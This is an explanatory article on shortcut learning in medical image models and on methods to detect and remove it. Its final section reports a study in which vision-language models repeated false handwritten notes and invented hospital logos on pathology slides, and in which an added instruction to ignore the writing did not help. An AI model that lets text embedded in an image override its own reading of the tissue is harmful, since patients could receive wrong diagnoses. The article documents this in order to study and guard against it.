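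The last step is necessary because any two networks that read chest X-rays may pay attention to some of the same regions. OSCAR uses a partial correlation. With T for the examined model, S for the sex network, B for the balanced model and *r* for the ordinary correlation between two rankings, it equals

(*r*<sub>TS</sub> − *r*<sub>TB</sub> *r*<sub>SB</sub>) / √[(1 − *r*<sub>TB</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>SB</sub>²)]

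If the three correlations are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the result is 0.4 / √(0.64 × 0.75), or about 0.58. The researchers shuffle the regions 10,000 times to estimate how often such a value would arise by chance. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar heat, and shuffling ignores this, so the *p*-values may be too small.

In the chest X-ray experiment, where the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs, the examined model was trained on 4,975 films of women with fluid, 4,975 of men without it, and just 25 each of men with fluid and women without it. The partial correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one type of network and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the images. The correlation fell as they added more films from the two smaller groups, and it was close to zero when these groups together made up 40% of the training set. In the experiment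 on Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, which also had a strong planted link to sex, the correlation was 0.89.

OSCAR can also map the regions that contribute most to the correlation. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the map highlighted the lower face. Reducing the influence of such regions raised one network's accuracy in its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. On the chest X-rays, OSCAR detected the shortcut much better than it located it. The contributing regions were scattered, and the same correction raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% but lowered the other's from 34.6% to 33.4%.

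A team could use the presence of a drain instead of the patient's sex. It would need reliable records of the drains and enough films with each combination of drain and disease to train the balanced model, which it could not get if every diseased scan showed a drain. The images must also line up so that a given region covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient, which is realistic for chest X-rays but not for close-up photographs of moles. Even then, a high correlation shows only that two networks rely most on the same regions, and they may use different information within them.

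### Probing the inner layers

Each layer of an image network transforms the numbers from the layer before. Developers train a probe on the numbers from one layer, just as they train a source classifier on the features of a pre-trained network. If the probe can identify which held-back scans show a drain, the layer contains information about drains.

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use for its diagnosis. Achara and colleagues trained probes to predict sex from the next-to-last layer of their chest X-ray networks. For one type of network, the probes did almost as well on the balanced model (AUC 0.909) as on the model with the sex shortcut (0.924), although the balanced model was much more accurate in its worst group. For the other type, the difference was larger, 0.758 against 0.877. When the researchers removed the direction associated with sex from the biased models'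 final layer, the models' performance hardly changed. The models may have used other traces of sex that the probe hadn't picked out.

TCAV, which did best in the study with 200 participants, finds the direction in a layer's numbers that separates images with a tag from images without one. It then goes further than a probe by measuring whether a small move in that direction raises the score for a class. It detected the planted tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, and produced fewer false alarms than heat maps. Like a probe for drains, it can detect only concepts that somebody has thought to test for.

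### The 17 probes in MedCLIP

Developers can also train probes to predict the disease itself, to see at what depth a network starts to distinguish patients. In an earlier experiment, Boland and colleagues planted faults in images and found that noise spread over the whole image affected such probes in the early layers, while a small red square affected them in later layers. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, a network pre-trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. They attached 16 probes to successive blocks of its image encoder and one to the end.

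For each probe, they measured confidence as how far the predicted probability was from 0.5, and compared films with and without a drain. In the NIH films, confidence stayed low for the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a collapsed lung and stayed below 0.25 for those without one. In the second group, it was higher on films with a drain.

The researchers interpret this as a sign that the drain shortcut emerges in late layers, as the red square did. The depth is consistent with that, but a collapsed lung is also a local feature, and the network may have detected the disease itself in those layers. The confidence measure is also ambiguous, because probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both count as a confidence of 0.3. Higher confidence on healthy films with drains could therefore mean that the probe predicted disease more strongly or that it ruled disease out more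 strongly. Only the first would suggest that it used the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

The evidence for scanner effects is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues compared films from two manufacturers' machines in the PadChest dataset. For collapsed lungs, confidence peaked as early as the third block, which resembles the effect of noise across the whole image. But the test set had only four cases of collapsed lung from one manufacturer's machines, and that manufacturer's films also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the researchers couldn't tell what kind of shortcut the model was using. All the curves also ended at similar levels.

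For enlarged hearts, with more than 900 cases from each manufacturer, the researchers found no pattern that suggested a shortcut. The training data would lead one to expect this, since an enlarged heart appeared on 8.7% of one manufacturer's films and 9.3% of the other's, so recognising the machine would barely help the network predict the condition. Collapsed lungs were about eight times as common on one manufacturer's films as on the other's (0.64% against 0.08%), so recognising the machine would help more, but there were too few cases to tell whether the network did so.

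The missed drains in the program-generated records also make the comparison of films with and without drains less certain. The records list a drain on 46% of the test films without a collapsed lung, which seems very high, so the program may also have recorded drains that weren't there. A probe trained on incorrect records can perform poorly even if the network has the information, and a curve for films "without drains" is unreliable if many of them show one. The researchers' other examples of faulty data are an image in uneven shades of grey and an X-ray of a skull that PadChest lists with lung diseases.

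### From a suspicion to evidence of reliance

The table compares these methods with the paired edit test, which gives stronger evidence because it changes the mark itself.

| Method | What the team needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps of single scans | A reviewer who knows the anatomy | A suspicion, and sometimes the location of a known shortcut |
| Clustered heat maps | Many scans and someone to judge the groups | A suspicion, and roughly how many scans it concerns |
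| OSCAR | Records of the suspected feature and a balanced training set | Indirect evidence of reliance, and sometimes a location |
| Probe that predicts a mark | Records of the mark | That the network has the information |
| Probes that predict the disease | Records of the mark and enough patients in each group | A suspicion, and perhaps the depth at which the shortcut appears |
| Paired edit test | A realistic edit and a control | Reliance on the mark |

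When a heat map suggests that a model may rely on a mark, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing more maps from scans that carry the mark, for the class that the mark goes with. For the colour patches on images of harmless moles, that class is "benign". An edit test can then measure how much the model's predictions depend on the mark.

A team should check that its reviewers can spot a real fault in heat maps before it treats unremarkable ones as a good sign. It can add a small tag to the diseased scans in a copy of the training data, train a second model on that copy and confirm with an edit test that this model uses the tag. The reviewers then receive heat maps from both models, made from scans with the tag, without knowing which model is which. If they can't identify the faulty model, their approval of the real one is weak evidence that it is free of such faults.

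## Retraining a model that relies on a known mark

If an edit test shows that a model relies on a mark, developers can retrain it so that the mark no longer helps, or they can correct the scores it produces. The simplest way to retrain is to change how much each scan counts in training, while keeping the scans and the network's design the same.

### Reweighting the training scans

During training, the program multiplies the penalty for each scan by a weight:

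weight = P(label) × P(mark) / P(label and mark)

For an unmarked scan, "mark" in the formula means the absence of the mark. The numerator is the share of scans that would have this combination if the mark and the diagnosis were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. In the invented collection of 10,000 sign-off scans, the weights are:

| Scans | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
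|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, signed | 980 | 0.13 | 125 |
| Cancer, unsigned | 20 | 43.75 | 875 |
| No cancer, signed | 270 | 4.17 | 1,125 |
| No cancer, unsigned | 8,730 | 0.90 | 7,875 |

Signed scans now make up 12.5% of the total weight in each class, so the signature no longer predicts cancer. But the 20 unsigned cancers carry 87.5% of the cancer weight. The effective number of scans, (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*², is therefore only about 26 for the 1,000 cancers, compared with about 6,870 for the 9,000 other scans. A large network can also memorise the 20 unsigned cancers. Their weights then hardly matter, because the penalty for a scan that the network already classifies correctly is close to zero.

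Reweighting therefore can't replace missing cases. If the hospital had signed every cancer scan, there would be no unsigned ones to weight more heavily. Collecting 20 more unsigned cancer scans would double the effective number of cancers to about 52. Some developers repeat the rare scans instead of weighting them, which has the same limits.

### Why training on clean scans may not be enough

One possible fix is to continue training the faulty model on scans without the mark. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested this on chest X-rays. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings and added symbols to about 90% of the training films. The symbols matched the true findings nine times out of ten. The researchers then trained the network further on a random 1% of another dataset's films, without symbols. The table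 shows the average AUC for the five findings.

| Test films | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.872 | 0.814 |
| Symbols on films with the finding | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Symbols on films without the finding | 0.001 | 0.012 |

After further training on clean films, the network still followed the symbols almost completely. This is probably because the clean films contained no symbols, so the training did not penalise the weights that responded to them. A developer who tested only on clean films would have seen a respectable AUC of 0.814.

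Palepu and Beam also tried a network that had first learned to match X-rays with radiologists' reports. After the same further training, its AUC with the symbols on the wrong films was 0.648, which is much better than 0.012 but still poor.

The training data should show the mark on both diseased and healthy scans, as Nauta's experiment with pasted colour patches suggested. If the mark is easy to copy, developers can add it to images that lack it, for instance by pasting patches into malignant skin images as often as they appear in benign ones. The pasted patches have to look like the real ones, or the model can use the difference as a new clue.

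### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, which a small group of scans barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead divides the scans into four groups by diagnosis and mark, and looks for the network weights θ that minimise the penalty of the worst group:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(θ)

Here *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average penalty in group *g*. A signature detector would have a very high penalty on the unsigned cancers, so training would concentrate on them, but there are still only 20 of them.

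Another method, Just Train Twice, doesn't require a record of which training scans have the mark. Developers train one network, note which training scans it gets wrong, and give those scans more weight when they train a second. A signature detector would get the 20 unsigned cancers and the 270 signed healthy scans wrong, and these are the scans that need more weight. The method fails if the first network has memorised those scans.

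### Removing the mark from the network's features

Developers can also try to stop the network's inner layers from passing on information about the mark. One way is to attach two classifiers to the same features, one for the disease and one for the mark, and to train the layers that produce the features with the loss

*L* = *L*<sub>disease</sub> − λ *L*<sub>mark</sub>

The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. In this method, called adversarial training, the mark classifier learns to recognise the mark as well as it can. The minus sign makes the layers below the classifier change in the opposite direction, towards features it can't use to recognise the mark.

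Another way is to split the features into two parts, *z*<sub>1</sub> for the disease and *z*<sub>2</sub> for the mark, and to penalise any dependence *D* between them:

*L* = ½ (*L*<sub>disease</sub> + *L*<sub>mark</sub>) + λ *D*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>)

Researchers call this disentanglement, and they can measure dependence in several ways. Distance correlation is high if scans that are far apart in *z*<sub>1</sub> also tend to be far apart in *z*<sub>2</sub>, and zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information is also zero only if they are independent, but estimating it requires an additional network. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the overall distributions of the two parts.

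Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on three public datasets. On handwritten digits, the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was stroke thickness. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. On eye scans, the task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial noise pattern that the researchers had added.

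The shortcut matched the correct answer in 95% of the training images. In the hardest test set, it pointed to the wrong answer in 95% of images. The table gives the AUC on that set.

| Training method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Training time, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 min |
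| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation, with repeating | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 min |

The researchers prefer combining distance correlation with repeating the rare images. Mutual information did about as well but took far longer, over eight hours on the digits compared with three minutes.

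On the chest X-rays, rebalancing the data by repeating the rare images worked almost as well as the best methods. The difference was 0.01, much smaller than the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05). Of the two medical datasets, only this one had a natural shortcut, so a team should try rebalancing first and add disentanglement only if it improves the result.

Distance correlation probably needs the rebalancing because the two parts of its loss otherwise conflict. If disease and sex go together in 95% of the images, features that predict both accurately can't be independent. This doesn't explain why mutual information worked without rebalancing. The poor results of maximum mean discrepancy are less surprising, since two identical sets of features would have a discrepancy of zero despite being completely dependent.

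The benefit also depended on the strength of the shortcut, meaning how often it agreed with the correct answer. On the digits, the methods hardly helped until agreement exceeded 85%, and on the eye scans until it reached about 90%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The methods may not be worth using against a weak shortcut, such as the rulers in skin images.

### Penalising attention to a marked region

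Müller and Berens also list methods that penalise a network if a heat map shows that it relies on a shortcut. In a simple version, developers outline the mark on each training scan and add the following term to the loss:

λ Σ *a*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub>²

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel *i*, as in the simplest heat map, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The penalty is lowest when small changes to the mark leave the score unchanged.

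Like the heat map, the penalty reflects only the effect of small changes to the image, so a network can keep the penalty low and still use the mark. If the mark crosses the organ, as a chest drain does, the penalty may also discourage the network from using signs of disease in the same place.

### Borrowing features from clean data

Features learned for one diagnosis may be useful for another. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used this to avoid a shortcut in a study of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The task was to detect heart failure, and the shortcut was age. In the training data, every patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every other patient was younger. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

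1. They trained a network on two large public collections of chest X-rays.
2. They trained it further to detect pneumonia, using patients among whom age and pneumonia were unrelated.
3. They froze all its layers except the last, and trained that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed data.

The last layer could combine only 1,024 features that had proved useful for pneumonia, such as signs of fluid in the lungs. On a test set in which age and heart failure were unrelated, the AUC was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) for a network trained the ordinary way.

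The ordinary network had been trained only on everyday photographs before the heart-failure data, so the additional X-rays could explain part of the gain. They probably don't explain all of it, because networks first trained on the public X-rays without the pneumonia step also did worse than the full procedure. In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues used a slight blur as the shortcut and let it predict pneumonia too. The benefit shrank as this link became stronger and almost disappeared when the shortcut was easy to learn. The method also requires two diseases that look similar enough on a scan.

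A clean dataset for the same disease can serve as a guide even if it is small. In Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, a "teacher" network learns from scans without the mark. A "student" network then learns from the larger, faulty collection, with an additional penalty for disagreeing with the teacher:

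*L* = *L*<sub>disease</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> α<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Small classifiers attached to successive layers produce the student's predictions *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and the teacher's predictions *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and α<sub>*i*</sub> is the importance of layer *i*. The researchers compare several layers because they had found that some shortcuts appear early in a network and others late.

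They tested the method on collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and on skin cancer, with noise or a small square in a fixed position as the planted mark. The teacher had 20% of the training images, about 580 X-rays or 220 skin images. The mark agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of the student's training images. The next table shows the difference in sensitivity between diseased patients whose images fitted this pattern and those whose images contradicted it.

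| Training method | X-rays, noise | X-rays, square | Skin, noise | Skin, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The teacher helped even when the mark agreed with the diagnosis in every one of the student's images. On X-rays with the square, the gap was 0.08, compared with 1.00 for ordinary training. A gap of 1.00 means that the ordinary network caught every collapsed lung that fitted the pattern and none that didn't. Reweighting would be impossible here because none of the student's images break the pattern, and the teacher works because it brings in cases that do.

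The comparison somewhat favors the teacher, because Boland and colleagues had a set of images they knew to be clean, which the other methods don't use, and they did not tune Group DRO or Just Train Twice for these data. Both methods did better when the mark agreed with the diagnosis in only 75% of images. At that level, the gap for the square on X-rays was 0.33 with Group DRO and 0.26 with Just Train Twice, compared with 0.39 with ordinary training and 0.13 with the teacher.

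There may also have been other shortcuts in the teacher's images, even though they lacked the planted marks. Public X-rays of collapsed lungs often show chest drains, so the teacher may have learned to rely on drains and passed that on. To remove a real shortcut, a team has to find images without it, which for drains means collecting X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs.

### Correcting the scores

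Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network as it is. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model the disease rate among marked scans and the rate among unmarked scans, and that the model builds these rates into its scores. Developers can therefore convert the scores of both groups to a common disease rate. If π<sub>*g*</sub> is the rate in group *g* of the training data and π<sub>0</sub> the common rate, a score *r* becomes

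*r*′ = (π<sub>0</sub>/π<sub>*g*</sub>) *r* / [(π<sub>0</sub>/π<sub>*g*</sub>) *r* + ((1 − π<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − π<sub>*g*</sub>)) (1 − *r*)]

Suppose a collapsed lung appears in 75% of the training films with a drain and 25% of those without. Adjusting both groups to a common rate of 50% lowers a score of 0.60 on a film with a drain to 0.33 and raises a score of 0.40 on a film without one to 0.67, so the patient without the drain now ranks higher.

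The researchers fitted a separate correction curve to each group's validation scans instead of applying the formula directly, and gave diseased and healthy scans equal total weight. They report one AUC for the usual combinations (a collapsed lung with a drain, no collapse without one) and another for the unusual ones. A model that responded only to drains would have an AUC of 1 for the usual combinations and 0 for the unusual ones.

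| Network | Usual, before | Unusual, before | Usual, after | Unusual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained on these films | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 is no real loss, since most of the higher figure came from recognising the drains. Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet had learned to recognise collapsed lungs but that its final classifier had made little use of this information. The results support this conclusion, but the test set had only 100 films, 25 of each combination, so the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.73 runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.87. The correction seems to have gone too far for the two frozen networks, because they now do better on the unusual combinations than on the usual ones.

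The correction can't add information the model lacks. A model that detects only the signature, trained on the sign-off data, would give signed scans a score of 0.784 and unsigned ones 0.002, the cancer rates in the two groups. Converting both to a common rate of 10% gives every patient a score of 0.10, so the AUC is 0.5.

The hospital also has to know whether each new scan has the mark, because scans with and without it need different corrections. If a program misses a drain, the hospital raises a score that it should have lowered. To avoid this, Kina and Petersen propose a training method that penalises any difference in average score between marked and unmarked patients, separately for those with and without the disease. On a second X-ray dataset, this raised the AUC for the unusual combinations from 0.496 to 0.584, or to 0.613 when they computed the averages over the whole training set.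 On that dataset, correcting the scores worked better than either version of the training method or an earlier method that needs the location of the disease on the films.

### Which methods need the mark annotated

| Method | Mark recorded on training scans | Mark known on new scans | Can work if every diseased scan in the faulty data is marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or repeating | Yes | No | No |
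| Group DRO | Yes | No | No |
| Just Train Twice | No | No | No |
| Adversarial training, disentanglement | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Penalty on a region | Yes, with its outline | No | Possibly |
| Features from another diagnosis | Only to check the other diagnosis | No | Yes |
| Teacher | Only to choose clean scans | No | Yes |
| Matching average scores | Yes | No | No |
| Correcting scores | On validation scans | Yes | No |

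Most of the methods depend on the inventory of marks, and errors in that inventory carry over into the repair. For one of their datasets, Kina and Petersen had to train a program to detect drains. It had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 films, so they kept only the films it classified with the highest confidence. A hospital can't exclude patients whose films the program classifies with low confidence.

A retrained model may also switch to another shortcut. Müller and Berens point out that the COVID-19 datasets contained several redundant clues, including side markers and image borders. Developers should therefore repeat the edit test for the original mark and the subgroup tests for every other mark in the inventory.

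### Hospital traces in pathology foundation models

Foundation models are large pre-trained networks that developers reuse for many tasks, often without changing their weights, so any traces of the hospital they learn can spread widely. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models for microscope slides. All of them strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from, and their features predicted the hospital more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer for another, it was often because images from the same hospital resembled each other.

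The PathoROB benchmark measures this problem with three datasets that cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its robustness index is higher when images with similar features share a tissue or cancer type rather than a hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, so none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Adjusting the slides' colours and then statistically correcting the features did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

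In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised the index by 0.048 to 0.366. Most models ended up near 0.9, and their features separated the biological classes about as well as before. *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) combines two of the methods above for breast cancer. One network learns to recognise the hospital, and a student network learns from several teacher models while suppressing the features that the first network uses.

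A higher index doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, a statistical method for removing differences between batches, on the features of several foundation models. With one model and one type of slide classifier, ComBat raised a robustness score (out of 100) from 66.2 to 74.0 on one dataset but lowered it from 90.5 to 86.1 on another. The average over four datasets hardly changed, going from 81.4 to 81.7.

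### Should a model lose information about the source?

Researchers who use adversarial training or the robustness index regard information about an image's source as a defect, because any later classifier could exploit it. Kina and Petersen object that removing everything correlated with a shortcut can also remove signs of disease, and that developers who use a frozen network can't retrain it to remove this information. Lasko and colleagues go further and regard some information about the source as clinically useful.

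The benchmark by Müller and Berens partly tests these positions, because they also measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognise the shortcut from the features meant for the disease (50% is guessing). On the chest X-rays, it recognised the patient's sex in 67% of cases after rebalancing alone and in 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, but the AUCs on the reversed test set were practically the same. On the eye scans, the corresponding figures for the noise pattern were 80% and 55%, and the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Removing information about a shortcut can thus help, but a model doesn't have to lose all of it to stop relying on the shortcut.

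Results from other hospitals are more discouraging. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* applied five existing methods to models that used demographic shortcuts. The methods could reduce performance gaps between demographic groups on the original data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to five external hospitals. They also worsened other measures, which led the researchers to question whether removing such shortcuts is worthwhile. Evidence of this kind is scarce for foundation models. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies and could confirm independent external validation in only 173. They found no consistent ranking among freezing a model, retraining part of it and retraining all of it.

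The better choice depends on what the source information means for new patients. A signature that doctors add after the diagnosis has no legitimate use, so a model loses nothing by ignoring it. Correcting the scores would help little because all new scans are unsigned and would get the same correction, leaving the patients' ranking unchanged.

Correcting the scores lets developers account for real differences in disease rates between two hospitals. They can replace the common rate in the formula with each hospital's actual rate, and update it when the rate changes. A model without information about the source would need the hospital as a separate input to do the same.

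## Models that read the writing on a scan

An ordinary image classifier has to learn from its training scans that a mark goes with a diagnosis. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and answers in words, can skip this step because it can already read. It learned to do so from enormous collections of pictures and text, mostly from outside medicine. If a pathologist has written "T3" beside the tissue on a slide and a user asks for the tumour's stage, the model can answer "T3" the first time it receives a slide from that hospital.

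Many of the usual precautions against label leakage don't work for vision-language models. Making notes equally common on diseased and healthy slides prevents an ordinary classifier from using their presence to predict disease, but a vision-language model can still use their wording. A hospital can't clean or reweight training data that belongs to the model's maker. Even a team that does no training can have label leakage, because the writing in its test images can reveal the correct labels.

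An experiment with skin photographs supports the idea that the wording matters. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) added diagnostic phrases to the photographs and measured how far this moved the output of an image encoder (the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers) towards the meaning of the phrase. The average shift was 0.37 for the most affected encoder, where 0 means no closer to that phrase than to unrelated ones. Non-diagnostic text of the same length, size, position and contrast produced a shift of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

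*Dyslexify* (2025) traces the ability to read to particular components of CLIP, a widely used encoder that learned to match pictures with captions. Writing was easier to detect in the features of an X-ray version than in those of a skin version, perhaps because the "R" side markers on so many X-rays help teach an encoder to read.

### Notes on pathology slides

The main study of writing from ordinary clinical work is *A pen mark is all you need*, a December 2024 preprint by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues. The journal NEJM AI published it in 2025 as *Incidental Prompt Injections on Vision-Language Models in Real-Life Histopathology*. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that changes its answer, and "incidental" means that nobody intended that effect.

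The researchers first looked for pen marks on 3,795 slides of nine cancer types in the Cancer Genome Atlas. They found them on 11.6% of slides on average, from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Contributors may have wiped or cropped some slides before uploading them, so marks may be more common in daily work. Five German pathology institutes each checked at least 100 random cases from the previous five years. On average, 18.1% of their slides were marked, and 30.1% of the cases included at least one marked slide.

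Two thirds of the marked slides in Germany had readable text, which suggests that about 12% of all slides did. Only some of this text reveals a diagnosis. In the Cancer Genome Atlas, it included case numbers and institution names, but also tumour sizes and the number of lymph nodes with cancer.

### True and false notes on the same slide

Clusmann's team then tested three general-purpose models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and GPT-4o from OpenAI, on three tasks:

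- the stage of the tumour, for 14 patients with colorectal cancer (five options);
- the number of lymph nodes with cancer, for 13 tissue samples from patients with breast cancer;
- the mutation in 15 thyroid cancers (BRAF, RAS or neither).

Each slide image had three versions: one without writing, one with a correct note and one with a false note. The notes were made with Microsoft Word's handwriting function and placed in the emptiest part of the image. False stages and node counts were at least two steps from the true values. Each model received every version three times.

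In another experiment, the models had to identify the cancer on 15 slides of prostate cancer and 15 of ovarian cancer, choosing from five types. This time the researchers used a less direct clue, putting the logo of an invented "National Ovarian Cancer Center" or "National Prostate Cancer Center" in the corner of the image.

| Task and writing | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
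| Stage, no note | 38% | 50% | 68% |
| Lymph nodes, no note | 31% | 36% | 23% |
| Mutation, no note | 60% | 93% | 38% |
| All three tasks, correct note | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| All three tasks, false note | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Type of cancer, no logo | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Type of cancer, matching logo | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Type of cancer, wrong logo | 9% | 7% | 0% |

The most striking drop in accuracy was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the thyroid cancers. It identified the mutation in 93% of requests without a note and in none with a false note, although the tissue in the image was the same. Some of the other drops are less meaningful. Nine of the 15 thyroid cancers had a BRAF mutation, so Claude 3 Opus could have scored its 60% by always answering BRAF. GPT-4o showed little skill at identifying the type of cancer even without a note, since its 18% was no better than guessing among five options.

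Sebastian Försch, one of the study's leaders, confirms in EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models* that the models copied the notes, saying they "almost exclusively repeated the inserted information". Their accuracy of zero alone doesn't show this, since they could have been wrong in other ways.

The logos work like the hospital traces that inflated scores in Howard's study of the same slide collection. Howard's networks needed training data in which the hospital predicted the answer, but the name of an invented hospital was enough to influence these models.

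The first three tasks used the same 42 patients, so the sample is small. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that got all 42 wrong when given false notes could have a true accuracy of up to about 7% under that condition. Its accuracy without notes was 43% to 61% across the three tasks, so chance can't explain the drop. The sample is much weaker evidence about other organs, real handwriting or ink that covers tissue.

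### Telling the model to ignore the writing

The researchers tried two simple safeguards. They asked the models to flag suspicious or contradictory images, but the models flagged slides with false notes significantly more often than clean slides only in the mutation task.

They also repeated every request with an added instruction to focus only on the tissue and ignore any writing, watermarks or other artefacts. With false writing, accuracy across all four tasks rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. Neither increase was statistically significant. With correct writing, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, which suggests that the instruction made it follow the writing more closely. A hospital therefore can't assume that such an instruction will stop a model from relying on the writing.

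### Newer and specialised models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all three models several times. Repeating the first three tasks with a current model would take only 378 requests, but the closest evidence comes from other kinds of images. *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies. Without added text, the models had a median specificity of 0.59 for detecting tumours. With the text of a radiology report visible in the image, every model flagged every healthy patient as having a tumour, so specificity was zero. The study tested deliberate manipulation, but a model can respond the same way to a report someone has pasted into an image for convenience.

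*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) found that misleading words in everyday photographs still reduced the accuracy of leading models, though less when the language part of the model was larger. Newer models may therefore resist false notes somewhat better, but they still often misclassify tissue. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified 58 breast slide images as benign or malignant with an average accuracy of 69.4%, when always answering "benign" would have scored 55.2%. That study didn't test writing on the images, but a model that can't classify tissue reliably could improve its accuracy more by using a note.

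EKFZ for Digital Health presumes that models trained on pathology are less prone to the error. This is plausible for an encoder that has only processed tissue, because it can't read. It is less convincing for medical models that also take in text. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested general, medical and leading commercial models on chest X-rays with accompanying clinical text. When the text contradicted the image, accuracy fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the X-ray but keeping the original text had little effect on most models. The accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, fell only from 0.76 to 0.72. The text was supplied separately from the image, so the study didn't test whether models read writing on a scan, but it does show that a medically trained model can still rely on text over the image.

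### Repeating a colleague's diagnosis

One can object that a pathologist's note is usually right and that any colleague who picked up the slide would read it too. Clusmann and colleagues accept that most notes are correct, which is partly why they tested the logos.

But copying is a problem when the hospital wants a second reading. Suppose the notes on 1,000 slides answer a yes-or-no question, and 950 of them are correct. One model judges only the tissue and is right 80% of the time, regardless of whether the note is right. Another repeats the note. (The figures are invented.)

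| | Model that judges the tissue | Model that repeats the note |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 950 |
| Disagreements with the note | 230 | 0 |
| Wrong notes contradicted | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The copying model is more accurate and raises no false alarms, but it can't catch mistakes in the notes or help confirm that a note is right. When the model that classifies the tissue agrees with a note, the chance that the note is right rises from 95% to 98.7% (760 of 770 slides). When the copying model agrees, the chance stays at 95%, although a doctor who thinks two readers have reached the same diagnosis will feel more confident in it.

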